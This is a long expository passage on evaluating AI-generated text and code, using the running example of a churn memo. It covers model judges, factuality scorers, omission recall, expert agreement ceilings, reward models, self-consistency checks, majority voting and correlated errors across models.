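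In a pilot on three tracks from 2025, they tried judges based on two open models and, for comparison, a simple formula that combined word matches with the length of the answer. These are the values of Kendall's tau with the official rankings:

| Judge | DRAGUN (assessing the credibility of news) | RAG (answering questions) | RAGTIME (covering key facts in a report) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Formula without a language model | 0.53 | 0.26 | 0.38 |
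| Llama 3.1, 70B | 0.40 | 0.49 | 0.69 |
| Qwen2.5, 72B | 0.43 | 0.51 | 0.67 |

Both models are old, and current ones may perform differently. The figures still show that a judge validated on one task may not work on another. On DRAGUN, counting words agreed with the official ranking better than either model did, although the models were better at picking out the top systems. The high figures for RAGTIME also need some caution, because a tool running on Llama 3.3 produced that track's official scores, so part of the agreement is between two versions of the same model.

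### What a search agent's answer shows

A *search agent* is an AI system that writes a query, reads some of the results and uses them to decide what to search for next. These agents are hard to evaluate on existing test collections because they find documents that older systems didn't.

In *Boolean queries are all you need?*, Clarke and Smucker (2026) built an agent on GPT-5.5 that searches with Boolean queries. For the topic "what society issues did goth rock address", one query required "goth", "post-punk", a word such as "politics" or "society", and either "lyrics" or "themes". On 86 topics from the 2024 RAG track, the agent's NDCG was 0.534 when unjudged passages counted as irrelevant. It rose to 0.686 after Clarke and Smucker had UMBRELA grade those passages, 438 of which it rated highly or perfectly relevant. A system from Clarke's team that matched passages by meaning had scored 0.618,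 so the grading moved the agent from clearly below that system to clearly above it, although the agent's results were the same.

Neither score is fully reliable. The first penalises the agent for finding new passages. The second depends on a lenient model judge, and the agent had also used a model's relevance grades to rank its documents. Clarke and Dietz warned about this situation. Only human judgments of the new passages could show how many of the 438 a person would have wanted.

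Developers can avoid the problem by asking questions with one short answer. BrowseComp, a well-known benchmark that OpenAI published in 2025, has 1,266 such questions. The question writers started from a fact and worked backwards, adding clues that are hard to search for directly. A question might ask for the title of a research paper and give only the years it could have appeared and where two of its authors studied. An agent may have to read hundreds of pages to find the title, but a grader only has to compare a few words with the reference answer. Wei describes this asymmetry between solving and checking.

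A correct answer to such a question is good evidence that the agent can search persistently, but much weaker evidence that it can write a complete report. An agent looking for one paper can stop when it finds one that fits every clue. The manager's question about why customers left has no such stopping point, and an agent that has found 12 complaints about price can't tell from those 12 whether there are 30 more about a broken feature. A correct short answer also doesn't show whether the agent found reliable support for it, because an agent can guess a title from half the clues, or take it from an unreliable page, and still get full marks.

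Sourcing is easier to check than completeness. One of the judges that Farzi and colleagues tested uses a model to check whether the cited document supports each sentence that has a citation. That can expose a false citation, but a report can support every sentence and still leave out the main reason customers left. To look for omissions, the firm could have several different agents answer the same question, pool the tickets they found, and ask someone who knows the customers which tickets matter. This would reveal relevant tickets that some agents missed and others found, but not those that every agent missed.

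## Which parts of prose can be checked, and which depend on the reader

Suppose the manager's memo opens like this: "We lost 1,236 customers last quarter. We raised prices in April. Of the departing customers who contacted support, 40% complained about price." All three sentences are true, and most readers would conclude that the price rise drove customers away. But only 310 of the 1,236 contacted support, so the 40% comes to 124 people, a tenth of those who left. The memo also leaves out that customers whose price didn't change left at the same rate.

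It helps to split a piece of writing into layers according to what could settle a dispute about each.

| Layer | In the memo | What settles a dispute |
|---|---|---|
| Format and length | One page, in the requested file type | A program |
| Individual facts and citations | The figure of 1,236, a quoted complaint | The database, the tickets or another source, at a cost |
| Selection, emphasis, fitness for the reader and style | Mentioning the 40% but not the 926 people who never wrote | No outside fact, because it depends on what the reader needs and likes |

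The customer database can show that the memo left something out. Whether the omission matters depends on what the manager is about to decide.

### Format and length

Programs can enforce a page limit, find blank pages and confirm that a file opens. These checks are useful because formatting can affect which work experts prefer. *GDPval* (Patwardhan, Dias and colleagues at OpenAI, 2025) is a benchmark of 1,320 professional tasks from 44 occupations. On a subset of 220 tasks, experts in each occupation compared AI models' work with a human professional's. Formatting was the main reason GPT-5's work lost to the professional's.

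The researchers then gave GPT-5 a more detailed prompt, with instructions to turn each page into an image, look for cut-off or overlapping text, and write small programs to check for blank pages and page limits. Stray black squares had appeared in more than half of the model's PDFs, and the new prompt eliminated them. The share of PowerPoint files with egregious formatting errors fell from 86% to 64%, and the model's win rate with the experts rose by 5 percentage points.

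A program can confirm that the memo fits on one page, but it can't tell whether this manager needed one page or five.

### Why counting shared words fails

For many years researchers scored generated text by counting the words it shared with a human-written reference. The best-known scores are BLEU, introduced in 2002 for translation, and ROUGE, introduced in 2004 for summaries. The simplest version of ROUGE is

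$$\text{ROUGE-1} = \frac{\text{words of the reference that also appear in the output}}{\text{words in the reference}}.$$

The reference sentence "Most customers left after the April price rise" has eight words. "Most customers left before the April price rise" shares seven of them, so it scores 0.875 for word overlap even though it reverses the order of events. "The majority cancelled once fees went up in spring" means nearly the same as the reference but shares only "the", so it scores 0.125.

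This is the same reference gap, and it is wider for a memo than for a translation because the original text fixes most of a translation's content. Developers also trained models to maximise overlap scores, and the models learned to write clumsy text that scored well (Gehrmann, 2025, *Reward Models Are Metrics in a Trench Coat*).

*LFQA-E* (Fan, Ling and colleagues, 2026) shows that word overlap is a poor way to judge long answers. The dataset contains 7,323 pairs of answers to questions in 15 subjects. Annotators with relevant training decided which answer in each pair was better or called a tie. Every method tested could use an expert-approved reference answer. ROUGE, which measures word overlap, agreed with the annotators 52.6% of the time, not much more than a rule based on length alone (47.7%). Three people with doctorates, working from the same instructions, agreed with the annotators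 79.9% of the time on average.

Comparing meanings instead of words did little better, at 53.3%. The best language model reached only 60.9%, partly because the models almost never recognised ties. The models in the study are now old, so newer ones may have narrowed the gap with people, but ROUGE can't have done so because its formula doesn't change.

### Checking one claim at a time

A memo doesn't have to resemble a reference to be accurate. In 2023 Min and colleagues introduced FActScore, which ignores the wording and checks the facts one by one. It works in three steps:

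1. A language model splits the text into short statements that each contain one piece of information.
2. A search retrieves passages about each statement from a source such as Wikipedia.
3. A model decides whether the passages support the statement.

If the evidence supports $S$ of the $T$ statements in a text, the text's score is its factual precision, $P = S/T$. The sentence "We raised prices in April and lost 1,236 customers" splits into two statements, and a checker could look up the first in the price list and the second in the customer database.

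Min and colleagues designed the method for biographies, and others have since extended it. SAFE (2024) rewrites vague words such as "it" so that each statement makes sense alone. VeriScore (2024) skips statements that nobody could verify, such as opinions, and takes neighbouring sentences into account.

*Do Factuality Methods Make LLMs More Factual?* (Amatya, Setty and colleagues, 2026) reports a manual audit of VeriScore. Two of the researchers independently labelled 300 claims without seeing its verdicts. Where the two agreed, VeriScore was correct on 97% of the claims it had accepted but only 65% of those it had rejected. A pass is therefore good evidence that a source supports the claim, but a fail is mainly useful for identifying claims that a person should recheck.

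These error rates matter a great deal for the final score. In the same study, an untrained Llama 3.1 8B model had a factual precision of 35% on biographies. If the audit's rates apply, the true share of supported claims is

$$0.35 \times 0.97 + 0.65 \times 0.35 \approx 0.57.$$

This correction is rough because the audit covered several models and two kinds of task, and its rates exclude the harder claims on which the two annotators disagreed.

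Much of the trouble comes from the evidence, because a true claim gets the same label as a false one if the search finds nothing about it. When Amatya and colleagues checked the biographies against each person's Wikipedia article instead of web search results, precision fell by about 20 points. Jafari, Allan and Iyyer (2026), in *Beyond Precision*, also tested Llama 3.1 8B on biographies, with Wikipedia as the source, and reported a precision of 8%. The two studies used different sets of people and somewhat different methods, so their scores aren't directly comparable. Neither study's score measures the share of the model's claims that are true.

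People don't fully agree at this layer either. The two annotators gave the same label to 78% of the claims. In a large collection of human judgments that Gehrmann cites, raters agreed 73% of the time on whether a source article supports a summary. For example, careful readers will disagree about whether a source that says "may have caused" supports a summary that says "led to".

Numerical claims are less open to dispute. *SoK* (2026), a survey of formal methods for fact-checking, describes VeriFin, a system that checks financial claims by calculating from companies' filed data. VeriFin accepted none of 600 incorrect claims, while the methods it was compared with accepted between 6 and 92. A similar program could confirm the memo's figures of 1,236 and 40%, provided the firm had defined a lost customer.

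### True claims that mislead

The memo would get a perfect factual precision of 1, and would still get it if the writer added ten true sentences about the firm's history. Amatya and colleagues found that such padding is common, and that leaving out irrelevant claims lowered precision by 4 to 7 points on biographies and 11 to 15 on more general requests. Those figures are upper limits, because only 55% of the claims their filter removed were clearly irrelevant.

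Splitting a text into statements also loses the connections between them. Zheng, Lapata and Pan (2025), in *Long-Form Information Alignment Evaluation Beyond Atomic Facts*, took accurate summaries of books and television episodes and had a model retell the same events in a different order. In one example, Mike is violent towards Amy, they break up, and she later goes out with John. In the rearranged version, she goes out with John first, which seems to have provoked the violence.

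They then measured how often a checker scored an accurate summary above a rearranged one, where guessing would give 50%. FActScore reached 50.45%, and GPT-4o mini reached only 64.2% when it read the whole text at once. The rearranged summaries get the order of events wrong, which a checker can look for. A checker that also verified the order beat the older claim-by-claim methods by more than 8 points.

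Checking the order of events wouldn't help with the memo, because its events are in the right order and none of its statements are false. *SoK* notes that a claim can follow from the evidence while the reader infers something more from it, and that only the claim can be checked logically. The memo's reader infers that the price rise caused the losses, which the memo never states.

Emphasis can have the same effect. In each of 160 scenarios, *JANUS* (Giannouris, Kabir and Ananiadou, 2026) gave 12 model configurations six true facts about a decision, three favourable and three adverse, and asked for a short summary under two prompts. One prompt was neutral, and the other gave the model a role and a goal, such as encouraging people to sign up for a financial product.

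When given a goal, the models still included nearly all the adverse facts. Even the model that changed most dropped only about one more adverse fact than favourable fact per eleven scenarios. But the models put favourable facts ahead of adverse ones in an extra 4% to 17% of comparisons and used more flattering wording, such as describing a maximum cost of $8,900 as "just $8,900".

Omission is probably a bigger problem in practice than in this experiment. A short summary has room for six facts, but a memo based on 40,000 tickets has to leave out almost everything.

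### Checking for omissions

A checker can detect an omission only if it has a list of what the text should contain. SAFE uses no such list. It sets a target number of facts, $K$, and calculates recall as $\min(1, S/K)$, where $S$ is the number of true statements in the text. With a target of 20, any 20 true statements give full recall, even if the one the reader needed is missing.

Jafari and colleagues build an actual list. They retrieve documents about the question, have a model extract the facts, and have it rate each fact for relevance and for importance to the topic. These ratings give fact $k$ a weight $w_k$. If $c_k$ is 1 when the text covers the fact and 0 when it doesn't,

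$$\text{weighted recall} = \frac{\sum_k w_k c_k}{\sum_k w_k}.$$

For the memo, the list and weights might look like this:

| Fact | Weight | In the memo? |
|---|---|---|
| The firm lost 1,236 customers | 1.0 | Yes |
| Prices rose in April | 0.5 | Yes |
| 40% of departing customers who wrote complained about price | 0.5 | Yes |
| Three-quarters of departing customers never wrote | 1.0 | No |
| Customers whose price stayed the same left at the same rate | 1.0 | No |

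The memo has a precision of 1 but a recall of 0.6, because it covers only three of the five facts. Its weighted recall is lower, at 0.5, because the missing facts are among the most important.

Jafari and colleagues tested six fairly small, older models and concluded that models are better at precision than at recall. That holds for two of their three question sets, but on the third, half of the models had higher recall than precision.

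The method works best where somebody has already written down what matters, as Wikipedia does for well-known people. No document lists the important facts about the firm's lost customers. To find the last fact in the table, somebody has to think to compare departure rates between customers who faced a price rise and those who didn't. A checker that draws its list from the same tickets as the memo will probably miss it too.

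People face the same difficulty. For *AuditFraudBench* (2026), annotators judged whether passages in companies' financial reports were misleading, even if no sentence was false. A passage might credit growth to customer demand and omit that the company had recorded sales too early. The annotators could recognise the omission because they had evidence from enforcement cases, in which investigators had already uncovered the missing facts.

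The weights also depend on the reader. If the manager is deciding whether to reverse the price rise, the last fact in the table matters more than all the others. If the manager only has to report the number of lost customers to the board, the first fact may be enough.

### How far experts agree

The judgment of suitable readers is the nearest thing to ground truth on selection, emphasis and style, but even experts often disagree. In *GDPval*, Patwardhan and colleagues had experts compare a model's work with a human's without being told which was which. Each comparison took over an hour on average. A verdict scored 1 if the expert preferred the model's work, 0 if the expert preferred the human's and 0.5 for a tie, and agreement between two verdicts was 1 minus the difference between their scores. Agreement was 70.8% between two experts and 65.7% between an expert and an automated grader built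 on GPT-5.

The grader seems to be only 5 points short of human performance, but agreement between two experts isn't the highest score a grader could get. Suppose each expert independently sides with the majority view of the profession with probability $q$. Two experts agree if both side with the majority or both go against it, so their agreement is

$$a = q^2 + (1-q)^2, \qquad \text{which gives} \qquad q = \frac{1 + \sqrt{2a-1}}{2}.$$

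With $a = 0.708$, $q$ is about 0.82. A perfect predictor of the majority view would match a single expert about 82% of the time, and no grader could do better without knowing something about that expert.

On this model the automated grader is about 17 points below the ceiling. Its 65.7% also implies how often it picks the majority's choice, a share $m$ that satisfies

$$0.657 = qm + (1-q)(1-m).$$

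The answer is about 74%, compared with 82% for a single expert.

The calculation assumes that all comparisons are equally hard, but difficulty clearly varies, since the experts agreed most about the weaker models, whose work was easy to tell from a professional's. If the experts were instead unanimous on 42% of comparisons and evenly split on the rest, they would still agree about 71% of the time, but a perfect predictor would also match a single expert only 71% of the time, because it could do no better than chance on the even splits. The real ceiling is between 71% and 82%, which puts the grader between 5 and 17 points below it. Ties add some uncertainty, because the formula assumes only two possible verdicts.

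A win or a loss is also weak evidence of how good the work was. When other experts reviewed comparisons that GPT-5 had lost, they most often rated its work acceptable but not as good as the human's. They rated it bad or catastrophic about 29% of the time, and better than the human's 23% of the time. The win rate counts a memo that narrowly lost the same as one that recommended something illegal, though a manager could use only the first.

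### Experts and general readers

Who judges prose can matter more than how many people judge it. In *Readers Prefer Outputs of AI Trained on Copyrighted Books* (Chakrabarty, Ginsburg and Dhillon, 2025), graduates of leading American creative writing programmes and three AI models wrote short passages in the style of 50 well-known authors. Then 28 readers with the same kind of training and 516 college-educated general readers judged the passages without knowing which ones humans had written.

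When the models worked from a prompt, the trained readers strongly preferred the human writing for quality (odds ratio 0.13), while the general readers preferred the AI writing (1.82). An odds ratio of 1 means no preference, and lower values mean a preference for the human writing. In a similar comparison, *Can Good Writing Be Generative?* (2026) reports that experts chose the human passage 82.7% of the time, 38.7 percentage points more often than general readers did.

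Once a model had been trained further on one author's complete works, both groups preferred the AI passages, with estimated probabilities of 58% for trained readers and 70% for general readers. This seems partly because the extra training removed clichés and other habits that the trained readers had noticed and disliked. The study used models from 2024, so it doesn't show how readers would rate current ones. It does show that one audience can prefer human writing when another doesn't.

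The general readers also disagreed much more among themselves. The usual measure of agreement is Cohen's kappa, which is 0 if people agree no more than by chance and 1 if they always agree. Kappa for the quality of the prompted passages was 0.41 among trained readers and 0.08 among general readers. General readers chose human and AI passages about equally often, so a kappa of 0.08 means two of them agreed roughly 54% of the time. By the formula above, a perfect predictor of their majority view would match a single general reader at most 64% of the time.

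### What a preference score predicts

Developers can train a *reward model* to predict such preferences. It learns from pairs of texts to give a higher score to the one people preferred.

Fein, Russo and colleagues (2026) tested this on fiction in *LitBench*. Their test set has 2,480 pairs of human-written stories from a Reddit forum where users post stories in response to prompts, and the preferred story in each pair is the one with more upvotes. They used only pairs in which the preferred story was posted later, so that it hadn't had more time to collect votes. They also balanced the pairs for length, because the longer story had won 65% of the time.

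The best general-purpose model, Claude 3.7 Sonnet, picked the preferred story 73% of the time. Reward models trained on about 44,000 similar pairs reached 78%. When the pairs weren't balanced for length, a reward model mostly learned to pick the longer story.

The 78% doesn't carry over well to other writing, because the reward model learned more about what this forum likes than about good writing in general. Fein and colleagues had two GPT models write new stories, then asked 46 people to choose between the stories that the reward model ranked best and worst for each prompt. The readers chose the top-ranked story 56.4% of the time. If they disagreed as much as the general readers in the study by Chakrabarty and colleagues, even a perfect predictor would have reached only 64%, so 56.4% is better than it looks. But on five other collections of writing preferences, the reward model scored between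 47% and 67%, with only one score above 54%.

*Beyond Correctness* (2025) removes more of the easy clues by comparing creative texts in English and Chinese and leaving out pairs with factual mistakes, serious grammatical errors or large differences in length. In each of its 1,800 pairs, at least two of three trained annotators agreed on the better text. Conventional reward models picked that text 52.7% of the time and general-purpose models 53.9%, where guessing would give 50%. Such models often do far better on benchmarks in which the worse answer contains an error, so much of their success there may come from detecting errors.

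*Beyond Correctness* concludes that judging style may require a reward model to write out its reasoning before deciding, but the evidence is thin. One model that does this reached 81.8% on the English pairs, while two similar models that also reason scored only 56.8% and 62.5%. In *LitBench*, adding written reasoning lowered accuracy from 78% to 72%.

### When disagreement is noise and when it is taste

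Some disagreement is due to error. An expert who prefers a spreadsheet because they overlooked a wrong total would change their mind if a colleague pointed it out. Adding raters helps with such mistakes. If each expert independently sides with the majority view 82% of the time, a majority vote of three experts matches that view about 92% of the time, and a vote of five about 96%.

Other disagreement would survive any amount of discussion, because the readers want different things. An agreement figure can't distinguish the two cases. Suppose 70% of verdicts favour text A over text B:

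| Cause of the split | Two readers agree | One reader gives the same verdict twice |
|---|---|---|
| Noise: every reader has a 70% chance of picking A each time | 58% | 58% |
| Taste: 70% of readers always pick A and 30% always pick B | 58% | 100% |

The simplest way to find out is to ask the same people again after they have forgotten their first answer. Another is to check whether the split follows a known difference between the readers, as it did with trained and general readers. *The Reader is the Metric* (2025) looked for such patterns in studies of AI fiction that had reached conflicting results. It found two main types of reader, one of which was mostly non-experts and favoured rich but accessible language. Studies with different mixes of readers could therefore reach opposite conclusions without either being wrong.

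*User-centric Subjective Leaderboard by Customizable Reward Modeling* (2025) argues that developers should use differences in preference instead of treating them as noise. It cites agreement of 70% to 80% between people and describes subjective preferences as splitting about 70 to 30. These figures are inconsistent, because a 70 to 30 split would produce agreement of only 58%. If all the questions are equally hard, agreement of 70% to 80% implies that 82% to 89% of people share the majority view. The argument for serving different tastes is still good, but it needs evidence that individual readers are consistent.

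If readers really differ in what they prefer, averaging their ratings can select the wrong text. Suppose the firm's finance director rates one memo 9 out of 10 because it starts with the lost revenue, and the head of support gives it 3. A second memo starts with the complaints and gets the opposite ratings. A third covers a bit of everything, and both give it 7. The third memo has the highest average, but the firm would do better to send the first to the finance director and the second to the head of support.

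## Checks that need no labels: agreement, self-written tests and consistency rules

Suppose a model writes ten queries to count the customers a firm lost last quarter, and six return 1,236 while four return 1,412. If the question has one right answer, at least four of the queries are wrong, and the firm can know this without a gold query or an expert. If all ten had returned the same wrong number, the firm would have had no warning.

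*Label-free checks* test whether outputs that ought to agree do agree, without using a reference answer or a human verdict. Disagreement proves that there is an error somewhere, but agreement alone doesn't prove that the outputs are correct, because they can all repeat the same mistake.

### Measuring how often programs disagree

Valentin, Madadi and colleagues (2026), in *Incoherence as Oracle-less Measure of Error in LLM-Based Code Generation*, apply this idea to code by measuring *incoherence*, the probability that two programs a model writes for the same task give different outputs on the same input. To estimate it, they have the model write ten programs. They generate inputs by making small random changes to a few examples, such as altering a number or shuffling a list. In each of 1,000 trials, they then pick an input and two of the programs at random and record whether the outputs differ.

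Incoherence puts a floor under the error rate. Let $\Pi_1$ and $\Pi_2$ be the two programs, $X$ the input and $f$ the correct function. The incoherence is $I = P(\Pi_1(X) \neq \Pi_2(X))$, and the error rate $E$ is the probability that a program's output differs from $f(X)$. If the two outputs differ, they can't both equal $f(X)$, so at least one program is wrong. The chance that at least one is wrong is no more than the two separate chances added together, so

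$$I \le P(\Pi_1(X) \neq f(X)) + P(\Pi_2(X) \neq f(X)) = 2E, \qquad \text{which gives} \qquad E \ge \frac{I}{2}.$$

Valentin and colleagues prove the same inequality. If two programs differ on 20% of inputs, the model's error rate on that task is at least 10%.

The inequality gives no upper limit on the error rate. If the output is always yes or no, a model that is wrong 10% of the time disagrees with itself in $2 \times 0.1 \times 0.9 = 18\%$ of trials, and so does a model that is wrong 90% of the time. A model that always makes the same mistake has an incoherence of zero.

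Valentin and colleagues tested 16 models on MBPP and HumanEval, two sets of short Python exercises. Among tasks on which a model's programs made at least one error, the check flagged an average of 69% in MBPP and 66% in HumanEval. These are shares of tasks, although the abstract describes them as two-thirds of incorrect programs. A flag doesn't show which program is wrong.

They report no false positives, which follows from their assumption that every input has exactly one right output. If a task allows several right outputs, as the SQL question asking for any two papers by an author does, the check can flag correct programs.

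Incoherence also ranked the 16 models much as tests against a reference program did, with rank correlations of 0.92 and 0.94. These rankings are based on how many tasks had any disagreement among a model's programs. Ranking by the average amount of disagreement can be misleading because it makes a consistent model look better than it is. Llama 4 Maverick had the third-lowest average incoherence on MBPP but only the eleventh-lowest error rate.

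Sampling more programs per task catches more errors but costs more. For GPT-4o on MBPP, two programs per task exposed 40% of the faulty tasks, ten exposed 72% and fifty exposed 81%, while the cost rose from under $2 to $44. Raising the temperature, which controls how random a model's output is, also caught more errors and hardly changed the cost. With ten programs, going from 0.2 to 1 raised detection from 54% to 81%.

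The averages hide large differences between models. The extended version of *Incoherence as Oracle-less Measure of Error in LLM-Based Code Generation* (2025) gives separate results for each:

| Model and benchmark | Faulty tasks flagged | Error rate on all tasks | Error rate on tasks without disagreement |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3 8B, MBPP | 94% | 40% | 15% |
| Llama 3 8B, HumanEval | 92% | 21% | 2.6% |
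| Claude 4 Opus, MBPP | 48% | 27% | 21% |
| Claude 4 Opus, HumanEval | 30% | 6.3% | 6.0% |

For the small Llama model, agreement between ten programs was good evidence that they were right. For Claude 4 Opus on HumanEval, it was almost no evidence, because the error rate was nearly the same whether or not the programs agreed. Both models are now old, but agreement may also be weak evidence for newer ones, since a stronger model makes fewer errors and those it does make may be more consistent.

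### When every sample makes the same mistake

An error goes undetected when all the sampled programs share it, at least on the inputs tried. *Underspecification does not imply Incoherence* (Richter and Papadakis, 2026) studies where such errors come from. One MBPP exercise asks for the maximum value in a list that mixes whole numbers, decimals and text. Claude Sonnet 4.5 consistently wrote programs that return the largest number, but the benchmark's tests expect the largest whole number. For a list containing 3, 7.5 and "apple", every program would return 7.5 instead of 3 and fail.

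Richter and Papadakis sampled ten programs per task from three models and counted the tasks on which all ten behaved identically and failed the tests. This happened on at least 3% of HumanEval tasks, 10% to 16% of MBPP tasks and 18% to 32% of the harder tasks in LiveCodeBench, a set of competitive-programming problems. The share rose to between 23% and 55% on versions of the MBPP tasks that other researchers had deliberately made ambiguous, incomplete or contradictory.

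Ambiguous requests produced varied programs on average, but on many tasks every sample followed the same reading of the request. Methods that question the user only when samples disagree can miss these tasks. In a simulation with GPT-4.1 mini on the ambiguous tasks, such questions raised the share of correct programs from 36% to 51%. By the end, the samples agreed on every task, so disagreement could no longer flag the wrong programs on the other 49%. The questions were of limited use because they came from differences between the samples. If two wrong programs differ only in how they treat an empty list, the model asks about empty lists and not about the error they share.

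More sampling helps only a little. Sampling 25 programs instead of 10 reduced GPT-4.1 mini's unanimous failures on MBPP from 11.1% of tasks to 8.5%. It takes about 300 programs per task to be 95% sure that a model has less than a 1% chance of producing another reading. Richter and Papadakis estimate that this would cost $391 for Claude Sonnet 4.5 on the 378 MBPP tasks.

Some of these failures are arguably faults in the tasks. "Largest number" is a sensible reading of "maximum value", and a different author might have written tests for it. In SQL, when all the systems disagreed with the gold query, they were usually right. A unanimous answer that fails a check is therefore a good reason to examine both the check and the answer.

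### Taking a majority vote

When sampled answers disagree, the simplest way to choose is to take the most common one. Ravuri and Amarasinghe (2025), in *Eliminating Hallucination-Induced Errors in LLM Code Generation with Functional Clustering*, do this for programs. They sample many programs, have a model write test inputs without expected outputs, and run every program on every input. Programs with identical outputs form a group. If the largest group contains at least a share $\tau$ of the programs, the system returns a program from that group. Otherwise, it declines to answer.

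The method assumes that correct programs behave alike, while programs with random bugs behave differently from one another. With 100 programs per LiveCodeBench task from GPT-4o and Claude 3 Haiku, it cut the error rate of returned answers from about 65% to 2%, but it answered only 37% of the tasks. With a stricter threshold, it answered 16% of the tasks and made no errors, but that is only about 33 answers, so the true error rate could be as high as 9%. Ravuri and Amarasinghe also chose the thresholds by looking at which answers were right. A user who wants a particular error rate needs some labels to set the threshold $\tau$, even though the vote itself needs none.

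On HumanEval, only four wrong answers passed the threshold. All four came from misread instructions, and adding one clarifying sentence to each task fixed them. On LiveCodeBench, the largest group's programs were too slow on nearly half of the tasks they failed. Comparing outputs can't reveal that, because a slow program can still give the right answer.

For SQL, a system can run several candidate queries and choose the most common result table. The model that Zhu and colleagues trained reached 93.0% on corrected BIRD questions this way. Because different queries can return the same table by coincidence, a stricter vote would use a solver like SpotIt's and group two queries only if there is no small database on which their results differ. If six translations of the manager's question stay in one group, their agreement is unlikely to be an accident of last quarter's data, but all six could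 still have left out the customers who kept a contract and stopped ordering.

Voting can also fail when a task has several right answers, as *Reducing Hallucinations in LLM-Generated Code via Semantic Triangulation* (2025) points out. Suppose a model is right 60% of the time, with its right answers split evenly between three valid outputs, and one mistake accounts for 30% of its answers. Each valid output gets 20% of the votes, so voting selects the mistake.

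Agreement is especially hard to measure in prose. Ten good memos about the lost customers would all be worded differently, so an exact comparison would find no agreement among them. A model judge can group texts by meaning, but it may split answers that mean the same thing or merge answers that don't. *Rethinking Uncertainty Evaluation in Large Language Models* (2026) cites audits that found about 94% accuracy for such grouping on short factual questions. But a memo makes dozens of claims, and two memos can agree on all the figures and disagree on why the customers left.

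A firm could split the memos into single claims and take a vote on each. That might catch an invented figure that appears in one memo out of ten. It wouldn't help decide what to include or emphasize, because the most common choice isn't necessarily what this manager needs. If all ten memos leave out the customers who never contacted support, voting on their claims won't add those customers.

### Tests and verdicts from the same model

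A model can also write the tests. CodeT has a model write many programs and many tests with expected results, then runs every program on every test. It prefers a large group of programs that pass many of the same tests. One bad test does little harm, since few programs are likely to pass it.

Self-written tests can miss errors because the programs and the tests come from the same understanding of the task. *Reducing Hallucinations in LLM-Generated Code via Semantic Triangulation* describes a LiveCodeBench task on which a model wrote a program and, independently, a formal condition for its output. Both contained the same error, so the program met the condition. Similarly, a model that treats "lost customer" as "cancelled contract" when writing a query will probably do the same when writing the expected result.

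Tambon and Papadakis (2026), in *Inferring Code Correctness from Specification*, try to reduce this problem with a method called TRAILS, which checks a single program:

1. A model reads the task description and lists different situations the program should handle.
2. It writes inputs for each situation and repairs or discards any that crash the program.
3. The program runs on the remaining inputs, and the system records the outputs.
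4. A model sees the description, one input and the output, but not the code, and decides whether the output is correct.
5. The system accepts the program if a large enough share of the outputs pass, with 80% working best overall.

Models copied programs' mistakes when they wrote specifications, and hiding the code is meant to prevent this. In one example, a program had to decide whether Alice or Bob wins a coin game, and it wrongly chose Bob. A model gave the same wrong answer when it judged the code directly, but when it saw only the input and output, it worked through the rules and found that Alice wins.

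Tambon and Papadakis score the verdicts with the Matthews correlation coefficient, which is 1 for a perfect check and 0 for guessing. On LiveCodeBench, three medium-sized open models scored between 0.51 and 0.66 with TRAILS, compared with 0.46 to 0.61 when they judged the code directly. On a harder set the scores were 0.25 to 0.43, compared with 0.19 to 0.33. The improvement is modest, and TRAILS used 12 to 22 times as many tokens (the pieces of text a model reads and writes). Tambon and Papadakis picked the 80% threshold after seeing the results, which may make TRAILS look slightly better than it is.

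TRAILS can miss errors that a person would find obvious. One program crashed whenever its first number was larger than its second. TRAILS threw out every input that caused a crash, in case the input itself was invalid, and approved the program on the rest. Hiding the code also won't help if the judging model misreads the description in the same way as the model that wrote the code.

### Rules that connect one output to another

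Some checks compare a program's outputs on two related inputs. They use a *metamorphic relation*, which is a rule about how the output should change, or stay the same, when the input changes in a known way. For example, the sine of $x$ always equals the sine of $\pi - x$, so a tester can run a sine program on 1.2 and on $\pi - 1.2$ and compare the results without knowing the sine of either number.

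Many such rules apply to databases and search engines. Adding a filter to a simple query must not add rows. If every customer belongs to exactly one region, the counts of lost customers by region must add up to the total. Narrowing a Boolean search from `melatonin` to `melatonin AND insomnia` must not add hits. A program can check a rule by changing the query, running it again and comparing the two results.

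Only some consistency rules catch the inflated count of 1,412. Filtering by price plan still lowers the count, and the regional counts still add up to the total, because they also count customers with two cancelled contracts twice. A more specific rule catches the error. It requires the number of lost customers to stay the same when an already lost customer is given one more cancelled contract. On a copy of the database with that extra contract, the faulty query's count rises to 1,413.

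Somebody has to think of that rule and check that it applies. If a search returns only the 60 best matches, narrowing it can bring in new tickets as others drop out. Adding a condition inside a `NOT` clause can increase the number of rows. A rule that doesn't fit the task can reject a correct program, and even a valid rule can miss mistakes unrelated to it. But unlike voting, these rules can catch an error that every sample shares, because they come from knowledge of the task.

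### How much independence matters

Voting works well if the samples make independent mistakes. Suppose a question has two possible answers, and each of five samples has a 60% chance of being right. The majority is right if at least three samples are, which has the probability

$$\binom{5}{3}0.6^3\,0.4^2 + \binom{5}{4}0.6^4\,0.4 + 0.6^5 = 0.346 + 0.259 + 0.078 \approx 0.68.$$

If the five samples always make the same mistakes, the vote is right only 60% of the time, the same as a single sample. Voting can even lower accuracy if some questions are much harder than others:

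| Chance that a sample is right | One sample | Vote of five | Vote of very many |
|---|---|---|---|
| 60% on every question | 60% | 68% | 100% |
| 100% on six questions in ten, 0% on the rest | 60% | 60% | 60% |
| 90% on half the questions, 30% on the other half | 60% | 58% | 50% |

In the last row, the vote gives the right answer on the easy questions and the model's usual wrong answer on the hard ones. An average accuracy of 60% doesn't show which row applies.

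Using several models instead of one helped in Ravuri and Amarasinghe's experiments, because one model would often settle on a misreading that the other didn't share. But different models also make many of the same mistakes. *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models* (Kim, Garg and colleagues, 2025) compared the answers of 71 models to about 14,000 multiple-choice questions. When two models were both wrong, they chose the same wrong answer 60% of the time on average, compared with 33% if they had chosen at random among the three wrong options. The same comparison on a leaderboard of 349 models, where most questions had ten options, gave 42%, compared with 13% for random choice.

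Some wrong options are more tempting than others, so models should agree on errors more often than random choice would predict. Shared errors affect voting in the same way whatever their cause. Models from the same company or with the same underlying architecture agreed more on their errors, but on the larger leaderboard each factor added only 7 or 8 percentage points. Most of the overlap remained between models with no obvious connection.

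Kim and colleagues also found that more accurate models had more similar errors, even after accounting for company and architecture. Goel and colleagues reached the same conclusion in *Great Models Think Alike and this Undermines AI Oversight* (2025), using a measure that adjusts for accuracy and factors in how likely a model is to choose each option. Their preliminary analysis suggests that training models to follow instructions strengthens the trend.

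*Do Large Language Models Know Colombian Law?* (2026) shows how shared errors affect a majority vote. When models got a question wrong, they chose the same wrong option 87% of the time on average. A majority vote of 15 models was right on 84.3% of questions, while the best single model scored 90.5%. At least one model was right on 98.4% of questions, but this is weak evidence of what the group knew, because 15 random guesses at a four-option question would include the right answer 98.7% of the time.

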